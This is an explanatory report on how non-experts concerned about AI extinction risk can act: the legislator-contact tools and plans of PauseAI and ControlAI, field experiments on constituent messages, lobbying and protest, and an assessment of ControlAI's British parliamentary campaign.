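# What non-experts worried about AI risk can do: contacting legislators, donating and joining advocacy groups

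## The advice, its origins and what the advocacy groups offer

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. The worry centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most tasks. Several AI companies openly aim to build it. Many people who worry about extinction risk are non-experts who do not work in AI research, AI policy or government. They are usually advised to write to their elected representatives, donate, or join an advocacy group such as PauseAI or ControlAI. PauseAI wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, and ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

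The question of what non-experts can do about AI risk comes up repeatedly on two forums that have long discussed the subject: the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which serves a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money, and LessWrong, which covers reasoning and AI. In mid-2023 a frustrated outsider on the EA Forum, in *Raising the voices that actually count*, blamed the AI community for "this gift of constant background anxiety" and asked why nobody had given ordinary people a part in the response. A LessWrong user who posted *I consider myself a middle of the road person on AI* had heard from acquaintances that worrying was pointless because nothing could be done, but went on to get a meeting with a member of Congress.

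In a blog post, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn describes a speculative scenario set in the late 2020s in which "most people are acutely aware of AI but powerless." Only employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military have influence. Hobbhahn's explanation is that AI changes so many things at once that public unease never turns into targeted political action. Advocacy groups are, in effect, trying to direct that unease toward specific political goals.

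### How the advice changed

Political action was a late addition to the advice for non-experts. Around 2017, people on the EA Forum who wanted to help but doubted their technical talent were advised to donate to research institutes, volunteer for organisational work, or study until they could do research themselves. Mainstream politics seemed too hard to influence.

Little had changed by February 2023, when a LessWrong user posted *Fighting For Our Lives*, an urgent call for ordinary people to organise that gave them few specific tasks. The user wanted Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI, to reach bigger audiences, and wondered whether amateurs could contribute to alignment research (the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend) through something like an online game. One reader called raising awareness "a lazy copout" and added, "Finding nothing for me to do about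 this, I do nothing." Another recommended joining the projects of people who already worked on AI safety. A third thought the problem was political and that politicians would follow if enough voters pushed, but had no group to suggest.

The advice to retrain also drew criticism. In early 2023, the blogger thezvi warned in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, making AI more capable and the situation worse.

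That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed it. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI the same year and took its central demand from the March letter, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published by the AI news site Transformer in November 2025. When the outsider on the EA Forum looked for marches, flyers and advertisements, they found only PauseAI, which then had a small budget and one protest coming up in the Netherlands.

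After that the answers became more specific. In July 2024 the podcast Clearer Thinking (2024) interviewed the charity founder Kat Woods about, among other things, what the average person could do. By spring 2025 Ben and Severin, two volunteers who ran sessions for PauseAI, had posted a directory of groups open to newcomers, and they judged PauseAI the best able to absorb them. When the US Senate took up a budget bill that year that included a ban on state AI laws, an EA Forum post, *Urgent Americans call your senators and tell them you oppose*, listed what readers could do in five minutes (call and email the Senate's leaders) and in ten or more (contact the Budget Committee).

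PauseAI now reverses the older advice. In *Take action*, its main list of things to do, the group suggests that people just starting in alignment research consider switching to advocacy unless they are extremely skilled. Its reason is that a new research career will not produce results in time without a pause.

### ControlAI: a form and a plan

ControlAI also dates from 2023. It is an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up, and Conjecture's head, Connor Leahy, now directs ControlAI's work in the United States. Its most prominent offer to non-experts is a contact tool, which takes one to three minutes by the estimate in ControlAI's *How You Can Help*. It works like this:

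1. The user chooses a location.
2. The user chooses between an email, a letter and a phone call.
3. For a written message in Britain or the United States, the user types in a postcode or address, and the tool generates a text for the right legislator.

The address matters because it shows that the sender is a constituent, someone who lives in the area the legislator represents. The last step varies by country. ControlAI's *Write to your MP* gives British users an email asking their member of parliament to sign ControlAI's campaign statement. Signing the statement is not the same as voting for a law. For American users, *Mail your Congress Members* produces a paper letter, which ControlAI mails. People elsewhere copy a text from *Write to your representative* and find the recipient themselves.

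That last text is a good example of a form letter, a message that a campaign writes and many people send with little or no change. The sender expresses concern, cites the CAIS statement and its eminent signatories, and objects that several large companies are still trying to build superintelligence. The sender then asks the recipient to call publicly for new laws against the threat, as a step towards a coalition for a ban, and offers further information.

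ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out the two-step strategy behind the form. The first step is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. ControlAI's own proposals are a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research and hacking, a requirement that companies show before running an AI that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and a licensing system for advanced AI. The second step is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including legislators, ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups, and persuade each of them to take a public position on those policies. The plan calls for national laws first, then an international agreement once enough countries have acted.

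ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* argues that a ban adopted by many countries and enforced by a treaty would deal with the whole problem, while other plans handle one component and rely on others for the rest. ControlAI deliberately made the plan public so that anyone could see it and join in, because it believes that people who knew about superintelligence spent years playing down the danger outside a small elite.

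ControlAI argues that politicians have not acted because most of them do not know about the risk. If so, telling them is the obvious remedy. But a legislator can understand the argument and still put economic growth first, or fear that a rival country will press ahead. Information alone does less to overcome those motives, which is presumably why the plan also asks for a public commitment.

ControlAI's *How to Help* lists the automated form as the main action for individuals in the United States. It recommends that organisations identify the officials who matter for AI policy, meet them, make the case and give them a policy brief. People who want to do more than fill in the form can sign up for a local Citizens Chapter or for MicroCommit, which sets a task of about five minutes each week.

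Other organisations run similar forms. CAIS's *Take Action on AI* is a two-step tool that looks up both federal and state representatives. With Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators*, the user can edit the message before the institute sends it, and the institute forwards any reply. The requests differ, so users may want to read the text before sending it. CAIS, for example, invites people to advocate "responsible AI development and regulation", which a legislator could endorse without supporting a ban.

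People can also use tools that serve any cause. 5 Calls supplies phone numbers and scripts for calling Congress. Resistbot is a chatbot for writing to officials, and since 2023 it has also been able to draft the letters. Resistbot's *Introducing the AI Writer* (2023) gives an example in which a user sends a link about the suspension of a Florida prosecutor and one angry sentence, and gets back a formal letter. This makes it harder to say what counts as a form letter, because the wording can differ between senders even though each letter takes almost no effort.

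### PauseAI: emails, meetings and local groups

PauseAI asks for a wider range of actions, and the most demanding take far more time. One version of its *Get Involved* page sorts them by how much time a person has. Five minutes is enough to sign a petition or do one of the small weekly tasks, and an hour is enough to write to a representative or talk to a friend.

PauseAI's *Email Builder* helps users draft an email. The user first picks a recipient. PauseAI suggests starting with someone who might attend the next international AI summit, then politicians with a record of acting on new technology, then the user's own representatives. The user selects a concern and a requested action from two menus, and the tool assembles a draft. Users fill in names and other blanks by hand, and PauseAI encourages them to read up on the recipient, say why they personally care about the subject, and mention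 recent local news. The standard text asks the politician to work towards treaty negotiations on "compute governance" (control over the computing power needed to train AI), with some mechanism that can stop a dangerous training run.

PauseAI calls emails "completely overpowered" because few people write, so a message stands out, and because a politician can think about a private email without taking a public stand. These reasons are plausible, but testing them takes a field experiment in which researchers contact randomly chosen legislators and compare what they do with what the other legislators do.

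PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* explains how people with no background in advocacy can meet with congressional offices. Every US citizen can approach three, those of one representative and two senators. PauseAI recommends allowing four to six weeks between the request and the meeting, and phoning if the office hasn't replied after two weeks. It favors Washington offices over district offices, even if the meeting is by video, because policy staff work in Washington. The suggested half-hour meeting consists of five minutes of introductions, ten on the problem (including a personal story), five on a specific request such as co-sponsoring a bill, and ten on questions about the legislator's views. The visitor then sends a thank-you email immediately and a reminder after two weeks, and perhaps has another meeting after a month. PauseAI also warns that the visitor will probably meet staff rather than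 the legislator.

The LessWrong writer spoke with the congresswoman herself. The congresswoman began by describing herself as middle of the road on AI and, by the writer's account, ended by saying she was rethinking that. When the writer asked whom else to see, she had a staff member arrange an introduction to a senator. The story is encouraging and shows that a determined non-expert can get a hearing. It cannot show what the meeting changed compared with what would have happened without it. Only one side has reported on the conversation, and people whose meetings went nowhere have less reason to post about them.

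PauseAI expects sustained work to happen in local groups, and it says volunteers are active in dozens of cities. A new organiser finds a partner, opens a chat group, recruits friends and students, and approaches environmental groups and trade unions that might sympathise. PauseAI warns against acting without a plan and supplies a sample plan, which aims to get a representative and two senators to publicly support an international moratorium. Its targets, which are modest enough for a small group, are ten opinion pieces or letters in local newspapers, fifty phone calls and fifty letters from constituents, some public events, and meetings with the legislators' offices. Volunteers can also join or organise protests, which up to late 2025 had mostly been small gatherings outside AI companies' offices.

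### Where the groups differ

PauseAI and ControlAI agree on the danger but want to restrict AI development at different points. Transformer describes PauseAI's demand as a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems, while the group's guide for local organisers refers to a moratorium on human-level AI. Either would restrict development earlier than the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants, which has no end date. ControlAI says it does not support measures that do not address extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres.

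The scope of the ban is less settled than the slogan suggests. The Direct Institutional Plan defines superintelligence as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. ControlAI's newer site, *Superintelligent AI*, defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Both definitions seem to set a higher bar than the ordinary sense of AI that far outperforms people at most tasks.

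ControlAI holds no demonstrations. Transformer describes its approach as closer to an "inside game", which means seeking influence through private contact with officials and companies instead of public pressure. That description fits its staff's briefings for legislators but fits its mass letters and online videos less well, so ControlAI is better described as using both private contact and public pressure.

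PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads it, while Meindertsma leads the international body. Ben and Severin list the two separately, each with its own website and online community. Newcomers could easily confuse them, so American volunteers may want to check which one they are joining or funding.

Unlike these groups, Stop AI uses civil disobedience, openly breaking the law without violence. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after PauseAI's leaders, by PauseAI's account, refused to let them take illegal action under its name. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That November, OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices over threats from a person with links to the group. Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence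 and assaulted a colleague. It condemned his actions and said it had alerted the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI US responded that it had never worked with Stop AI and that it keeps to nonviolence and the law. People who join a Stop AI blockade risk arrest, while the actions that PauseAI and ControlAI list are not meant to lead to arrest.

### Acting instead of despairing

Part of the appeal of taking action is personal. "Anxiety is pointless unless it leads to action," wrote the LessWrong user who met the congresswoman, and people who volunteer for these groups often say something similar. The remark combines a judgement that worry is wasted if it changes nothing with a prediction that people who act will feel better.

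The prediction is untested for AI. The nearest research concerns climate anxiety, and even a finding that activists were calmer than other worried people would not settle the matter, because those who join a campaign may have been more hopeful or energetic to begin with. The fears also differ. A climate campaigner can count a closed coal plant as a partial success, whereas someone who expects a sudden extinction may see no comparable progress. Volunteering also means spending more time with the frightening material. PauseAI tells its supporters to be bold about the danger and to leave out caveats by default, and it compares other work to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Some people will find company and purpose in volunteering, but it may make others sleep worse.

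The advice thezvi gave in 2023 does not depend on the result of such a study. Thezvi advised people who are frightened of AI to still save money, have children if they want them, and stay healthy, partly because a normal future may arrive and partly because burnt-out people are little help to anyone. Thezvi encouraged those who want to fight to go ahead, but to "do that while also living a normal life".

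## Experiments on contacting legislators and on protest

Two field experiments have tested whether messages from constituents change how legislators vote. Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, ran the first, which used emails in New Hampshire. He and Richard Cole ran the second, which used phone calls in Michigan. Both found surprisingly large effects, but on little-known state bills. None of the main experiments on legislators and protest, including these two, dealt with AI policy.

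### Emails in New Hampshire, phone calls in Michigan

The New Hampshire experiment, which Bergan published in 2009, was part of a campaign for smoke-free workplaces. According to *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020), Bergan randomly assigned 120 state legislators to receive emails from the campaign's supporters or to receive none, then compared how the two groups voted. Legislators in the email group received about three messages each and were about 20 percentage points more likely to side with the campaign on two key votes.

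That figure is very imprecise. If half of the 120 legislators were in each group and the votes were fairly close, the margin of error would be about 18 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points. Adjusting for party and past votes can narrow the range. An experiment this small can also detect only large effects, and small studies that do find an effect often overestimate it.

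The Michigan experiment was slightly larger, with 148 legislators. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, worked with a health charity that wanted a law requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. Callers phoned constituents, told them about a student who had killed himself after an assault, and offered to connect them to their legislator's office on the spot. The legislators were in four groups, with targets of 0, 22, 33 and 65 calls over two weeks. Legislators in the three groups assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the group assigned none.

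More calls made no detectable difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a few calls may be enough. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 37 members, and two groups that small would have to differ by roughly 20 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. So 65 calls could have worked noticeably better or worse than 22 without the experiment detecting it. No group received only one call or only five, so the results also don't show how few would have been enough.

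Bergan also warns that bullying was a low-profile issue on which the parties had no settled positions, and expects smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues. The bill's opponents included a conservative Christian group and some Republicans who saw it as a way to promote gay rights, but no large industry stood to lose from it. Some AI bills may be similarly obscure. A ban on superintelligence is a much harder case because it would threaten the plans of some of the world's richest companies.

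### Telling legislators what their district thinks

Calls might work partly because legislators learn about local opinion from them. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested the effect of this information more directly. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Among the others, Magee reports almost no relationship between local opinion and the vote.

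This method helps a campaign only where the public already agrees with it, because legislators whose districts disliked the spending had more reason to vote no. It also may not have changed what became law. The bill, a tax rebate, passed the state House by 51 votes to 16, according to Vote Smart, which records legislative votes. About 18 members would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

In a later attempt to inform legislators, Kalla and Porter (2020, *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*) invited 2,346 of them to look at an online dashboard of opinion in their districts. Only 11% looked in the first of two experiments and 2.3% in the second, despite many reminders and other outreach. Those who looked were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

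Differences between the two experiments help reconcile their results. New Mexico's legislators received a local survey on a decision they were about to make, whereas the dashboard offered general polling that legislators had to look up. The New Mexico experiment also measured votes, while the dashboard experiment measured knowledge of public opinion. Campaigns should probably send a short, relevant result just before a vote, since legislators are likely to leave a link to a mass of national polling unopened.

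Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. The results mostly supported the view that representation works through selection, meaning that voters choose people who already share their outlook. They gave little support to theories in which legislators follow local opinion to get re-elected. If that is right, who wins the seat may matter more than letters sent to the winner afterwards.

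### Why lobbyists did no better

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found no sign, in four field experiments in two state legislatures, that a professional lobbyist can achieve more than a member of the public. In each experiment, a lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about bills, and the researchers then checked whether legislators publicly supported them.

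The first experiment is the most relevant to non-experts because the "lobbyist" was an unpaid citizen advocate. He was a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, and he met in person with 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him to discuss bills on veterans' affairs. Legislators co-sponsored (put their names to) 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3% of the bills in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the bills, the researchers could rule out an increase much above 3 percentage points. This is discouraging for anyone planning the kind of office visit PauseAI recommends, although the advocate wasn't a constituent of most of the legislators he met.

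A member of the legislature's staff gave the same briefing to other legislators, who co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than outsiders. The raw percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because by chance the staff member had covered more of the popular bills. The adjusted effect was 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect.

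The other three experiments used emails from representatives of colleges and universities and counted how many legislators tweeted support for education funding, which hardly any did. In two of these experiments, the control group also received the request to tweet, but without the factual briefing. Those two therefore show that the briefing added nothing, but not whether the contact itself had an effect.

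So constituents' messages seemed to work in Bergan's experiments and lobbyists' information failed in these, and several differences might explain it:

- **The sender.** A constituent can vote for or against the legislator. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan in which calls from an interest group's staff had no effect, while there was some evidence that constituents' calls did.
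- **The content.** Bergan's messages showed that local people cared. The lobbyists mainly supplied facts.
- **The outcome.** A legislator has to vote one way or another on a bill that reaches the floor, but can easily ignore a request to tweet or co-sponsor.
- **Chance.** Bergan's two experiments were small, and their large effects may not hold up.

Camp and colleagues also argue that most appeals to legislators must fail most of the time. Legislators face pressure from parties, donors, the media and the public all at once, and these pressures can't all have large, independent effects on the same vote.

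Private contact can still work in some circumstances. In an experiment that Magee describes, lobbyists approached some members of a 120-seat state legislature in their offices and others in social settings such as restaurants. Of those approached socially, 19.5% publicly supported the lobbyists' policy, compared with 7.5% of those approached in their offices and 7.9% of those nobody contacted. In another experiment, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior policymakers were available three to four times as often when the request identified the visitors as donors rather than simply as constituents. Most volunteers can't make campaign donations or take legislators to dinner.

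Studies of real campaigns find more evidence that constituents have influence, but they are less able to separate cause from effect. Smith, a former Missouri state senator, found in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* that constituent contacts appeared to influence whether bills passed, while campaign contributions did not. However, people may write more about bills that were already likely to pass. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues found that letters of support from smaller, less politically active groups raised a bill's chances in committee, particularly when the groups were of different kinds. Because these letters came from organisations rather than individuals, the finding gives some support to PauseAI's advice to approach unions and environmental groups.

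### Personal messages, form letters and visits

Legislators' staff consistently say they prefer personal messages. Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* is based on 2004 interviews with 77 state legislative offices, conducted for an animal charity. Nearly all the offices found form letters annoying. They rated phone calls and visits as more influential than letters or emails, even though they found calls disruptive. But some offices counted form letters the same as personal ones, and a form email from a constituent ranked above a personal message from outside the district. A form letter with a local address may still be worth sending for someone with only two minutes to spare.

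Congressional staff have given similar answers. In a 2010 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that studies how Congress works, 97% said that a constituent's visit would have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker. In another survey, about 70% said that fewer than 50 personal messages would be enough for their office to consider a request. An earlier study by the foundation found that staff were frustrated by a growing number of lower-quality messages and increasingly distrusted the organisations behind them, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Study Points to Improvements in Communication With Congress in Digital Age*.

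Part of the reason may be that email is so easy to send. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that when sending another message takes almost no money or effort, the number of messages no longer shows how much people care. In its survey of state legislators, message volume had no effect on responses to high-profile issues and a negative effect on low-profile ones. This seems at odds with Bergan's results, where low-profile issues looked more promising. The explanation may be that legislators react differently to a few messages than to a very large number.

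These interviews are weak evidence about whether contacting an office changes votes. Staff have an obvious reason to tell a researcher that their office listens to constituents. They may also not know what changed their boss's mind, and a visit they remember vividly may have had no effect. Interviews are a good guide to how an office sorts its mail and which messages irritate staff, but they can't show what the legislator would have done without the mail.

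A friendly reply doesn't prove success either. In an experiment described by Magee, researchers sent all 100 US senators letters for and against immigration. Senators who replied to both tailored their answers, and were nearly twice as likely to mention something they had done in favour of immigration when the writer supported it. Someone who writes about AI and gets a reply expressing concern should ask for a specific public commitment.

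In 2020, before Resistbot offered AI-written letters, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model. *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023) reports that legislators replied to the AI-written emails almost as often as to the students' emails, with a gap of less than 2 percentage points. The experiment measured replies, not votes. It also took place before most offices had reason to suspect AI. If they now assume that any fluent letter might be machine-written, the advantage of writing a personal one could shrink, though a phone call or visit is harder to fake.

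### From a statehouse to Congress

New Hampshire's legislators represent only about 3,000 people each, so three emails amounted to one per thousand residents. Michigan House members represent about 90,000 people each, and the smallest call group received 22 calls. The table shows what the same rates would mean elsewhere.

| Legislator | Residents represented | Emails at the New Hampshire rate | Calls at the Michigan rate |
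|---|---|---|---|
| British MP | about 100,000 | 100 | 25 |
| US House member | about 760,000 | 760 | 185 |
| US senator for Michigan | about 10 million | 10,000 | 2,400 |

Congressional offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, and probably receive more now. At the 2013 level, 185 calls over two weeks would have been 6% to 9% of a House office's contacts, and a determined local campaign could make that many calls. Sending 760 emails in one week would have raised the usual volume by at least half. Indivisible, a progressive campaign group, says state staff have told it that 100 calls in a day could shut down a legislator's office in California, but this claim is secondhand and the group has an interest in encouraging people to call.

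Nobody has tested whether the effect scales with population in this way. It might instead depend on the share of messages that concern one issue, or on whether the legislator has heard about the issue at all. The British row looks encouraging for ControlAI's supporters, but British party leaders usually have much more control over how MPs vote than American party leaders have over their legislators.

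A cost model written for the effective altruism community estimates the cost of changing the result of a vote. It multiplies the effect of one message on a legislator's vote by the number of legislators, and then by the chance that a given shift in votes changes the outcome. For Congress, the model scales up the number of messages by population and then doubles it, assuming that Congress already hears more about any given issue. It estimates that 19,000 messages have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of one vote, which works out at $58 million per changed outcome, or about $30 a message. Most of the $30 is the value of volunteers' time, and the model assumes that they earn more than average and write every letter themselves.

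Several of these assumptions could change the answer substantially. Dividing the Michigan effect by 22 calls gives about half a percentage point per call, while dividing it by 65 gives less than a fifth of a point, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. The doubling for Congress is a guess. If the true factor were ten, the price would be $290 million. The model also applies only if the vote is close enough to tip. The vote on New Mexico's tax rebate was not close, and party leaders can prevent a vote altogether. Some campaigns, such as ControlAI's, count messages, but a campaign that asks for a general statement of concern may have no vote to change.

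Other errors would make the $58 million estimate too high. Form letters take perhaps a tenth of the time, and the New Hampshire emails may well have been form letters. Messages might also help a bill before it reaches a vote, for instance by prompting a legislator to sponsor it. The estimate is a rough guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. By the model's figures, one letter takes a few minutes and has about a one in 1.9 million chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress.

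### Recruiting other people

Most of these estimates depend on many people writing, and frightening messages may be a poor way to recruit them. Magee describes experiments in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Adding a paragraph on the threat to readers' health or food made them more concerned about the climate but reduced the number who signed a petition, by 13% for health and 15% for food. Levine and Kline attribute this to people becoming less generous with their time and money when they think about personal loss. Following PauseAI's advice to be bold about the danger could therefore persuade people but make them less willing to act, though those who already fear extinction may react differently.

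The same review reports more encouraging results from local organising. In a randomised trial across 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years in a campaign against selling alcohol to young people. They changed the practices of local police, shops and event organisers. A small group can influence local targets like these much more easily than national AI policy.

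### What protests have changed

The effects of protests are hard to measure because protests tend to be largest where people already support the cause. If a region with big rallies later votes for the protesters' side, it might have voted that way anyway. Some researchers have used rain to get around this problem, since it keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues, studies the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. The researchers compared places where it rained that day with places that had been about as likely to get rain but stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies and, later, stronger local Tea Party groups. They also cast more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their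 members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester led to well over one additional Republican vote.

This is some of the best evidence that peaceful protest can change policy. It still depends on the assumption that rain affected later politics only through the rallies, and because neighbouring places share the same weather, the study had fewer independent comparisons than the number of places suggests. The Tea Party also had friendly television coverage and a major party ready to adopt its demands. The study compared bigger and smaller rallies within a nationwide movement, so it provides little evidence about what a few dozen people can achieve outside an AI company's office.

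Violence can have the opposite effect. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests drew attention to civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, and nearby counties shifted towards the Democrats by about 1.6 to 2.5 points in presidential elections. Where protesters started the violence, news coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and order. Wasow also used rainfall to study the unrest after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, which was probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

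The range is wide, and the finding about nonviolent protest is less convincing than the rainfall comparison because it relies on adjusting for differences between counties. Violence doesn't always produce a backlash at the polls. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019) that local voters became more supportive of liberal policies after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. But many of those voters had reason to sympathise with the rioters' grievances, while a movement seeking national AI laws has to win over people far from any protest. Neither Wasow's study nor the Tea Party study shows how the public would respond to a blockade like Stop AI's.

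## What AI advocacy campaigns have achieved so far

The field experiments did not cover AI policy, so most of the evidence about AI campaigns comes from the groups' own records and from what politicians did afterwards. ControlAI's campaign in Britain has the fullest record. It began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author.

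### ControlAI's staff in Britain

Ninety-three of the 125 politicians sat at Westminster, split almost equally between MPs and members of the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees briefed British politicians. They held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after meeting them.

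That is a high rate for an unfamiliar subject, but the politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the argument than those who ignored the invitation. The meetings can't account for every signature. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different politician who hadn't yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatories. That leaves more than 40 who signed without a meeting or before theirs began, some of them by email.

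The statement they signed is milder than ControlAI's own goal, since a politician could sign it and still oppose a ban. In it, they cite scientists and AI company heads who have warned of extinction, and they describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. But they call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the government had already promised.

ControlAI has since used the same method elsewhere. In about nine months, one employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers, and the equivalent of 1.2 employees in the United States met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Andrea and Connor Leahy were among the witnesses. The hearings let them make their argument formally to legislators, though a committee can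 invite witnesses without agreeing with them.

### What the public's emails added

ControlAI's British supporters sent more than 10,000 emails, which the evaluators estimate directly produced 5 to 10 signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most were sent after mid-2025, and the evaluators say the emails do not explain most of the recruitment.

The 10,000 emails average about 15 for each of the 650 MPs, and the 5 to 10 signatures represent roughly 1% of the Commons. That looks poor compared with the New Hampshire experiment, but British supporters sent only about a sixth as many emails per resident as that campaign did.

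Emails compare better with briefings when measured by time. If an email takes one to three minutes, as ControlAI estimates, supporters spent between 17 and 100 hours for each signatory credited to emails. Three full-time employees spent roughly 60 hours over sixteen months for each of the remaining signatories. This comparison leaves out the time staff spent building the contact tool and the mailing list, and it relies on a loose estimate of what the emails achieved. Some of the politicians credited to emails might have signed anyway, and other emails may have helped ControlAI get meetings that led to signatures counted as the staff's work.

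ControlAI's combined figures for Britain and the United States are much larger. Andrea reports that more than 30,000 people sent more than 160,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2026, about five per person. An American who writes to one representative and two senators sends three messages at once, so the number of people is the better measure of support. Most of the messages seem to have come from the United States, but Andrea names no member of Congress who changed position because of them.

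### How the campaign compares with others

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited politicians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages. The most similar campaign is Zero Hour, a small group that has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. Zero Hour took about five and a half years to recruit 192 MPs and 54 peers. ControlAI gained supporters twice as quickly, on a subject that few politicians had considered. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

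The comparison changes if it covers only MPs, whose votes matter most for passing a law. The table includes two more of the eight: the People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on European Union membership, and the Big Ask, run by the environmental group Friends of the Earth.

| Campaign | Supporters counted | Time | Supporters per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 MPs, peers and devolved legislators | 16 months | 7.8 | about 2.9 |
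| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 |

By this measure ControlAI was level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two, both of which had help that ControlAI lacked. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and the early support of Boris Johnson, while Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had well over a hundred staff. The Big Ask also asked less of MPs, who only had to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that carries little risk for them. ControlAI's record is still impressive for three people, but the claim that it was among the fastest depends on counting peers and devolved legislators.

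The Big Ask is the most encouraging precedent for people who write letters. From May 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs asking for a law that would bind Britain to cut its emissions. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the campaign's launch, and the Climate Change Act, the first law of its kind in any country, was passed in November 2008. However, most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition. Nobody can say how much later or weaker the law would have been without the letters. ControlAI's British supporters have so far sent about one email for every 20 people who wrote letters for the Big Ask.

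The two evaluators have close ties to ControlAI, whose campaign they assessed. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found and which works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed this and invited criticism. They also chose the eight comparison campaigns themselves, looking for a varied set of well-known and fairly successful ones, and decided how demanding each campaign's request was. ControlAI might have ranked higher or lower if someone else had chosen the list.

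A campaign can also lose supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight, had more than 130 MPs before the 2024 general election and 49 after it. ControlAI is less vulnerable to one party's defeat because it recruits from several parties.

### From signatures to legislation

ControlAI's signatories have since put several proposals before Parliament. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment, NC12, to a government cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* sets out the text, under which ministers could have gained "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Ministers would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including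 the development of superintelligence.

The bill went through its remaining Commons stages on 16 June. MPs voted on three amendments that day and rejected one, on reducing dependence on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). NC12 apparently did not become part of the bill. In September, members of the House of Lords were still calling on the government to introduce an AI "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

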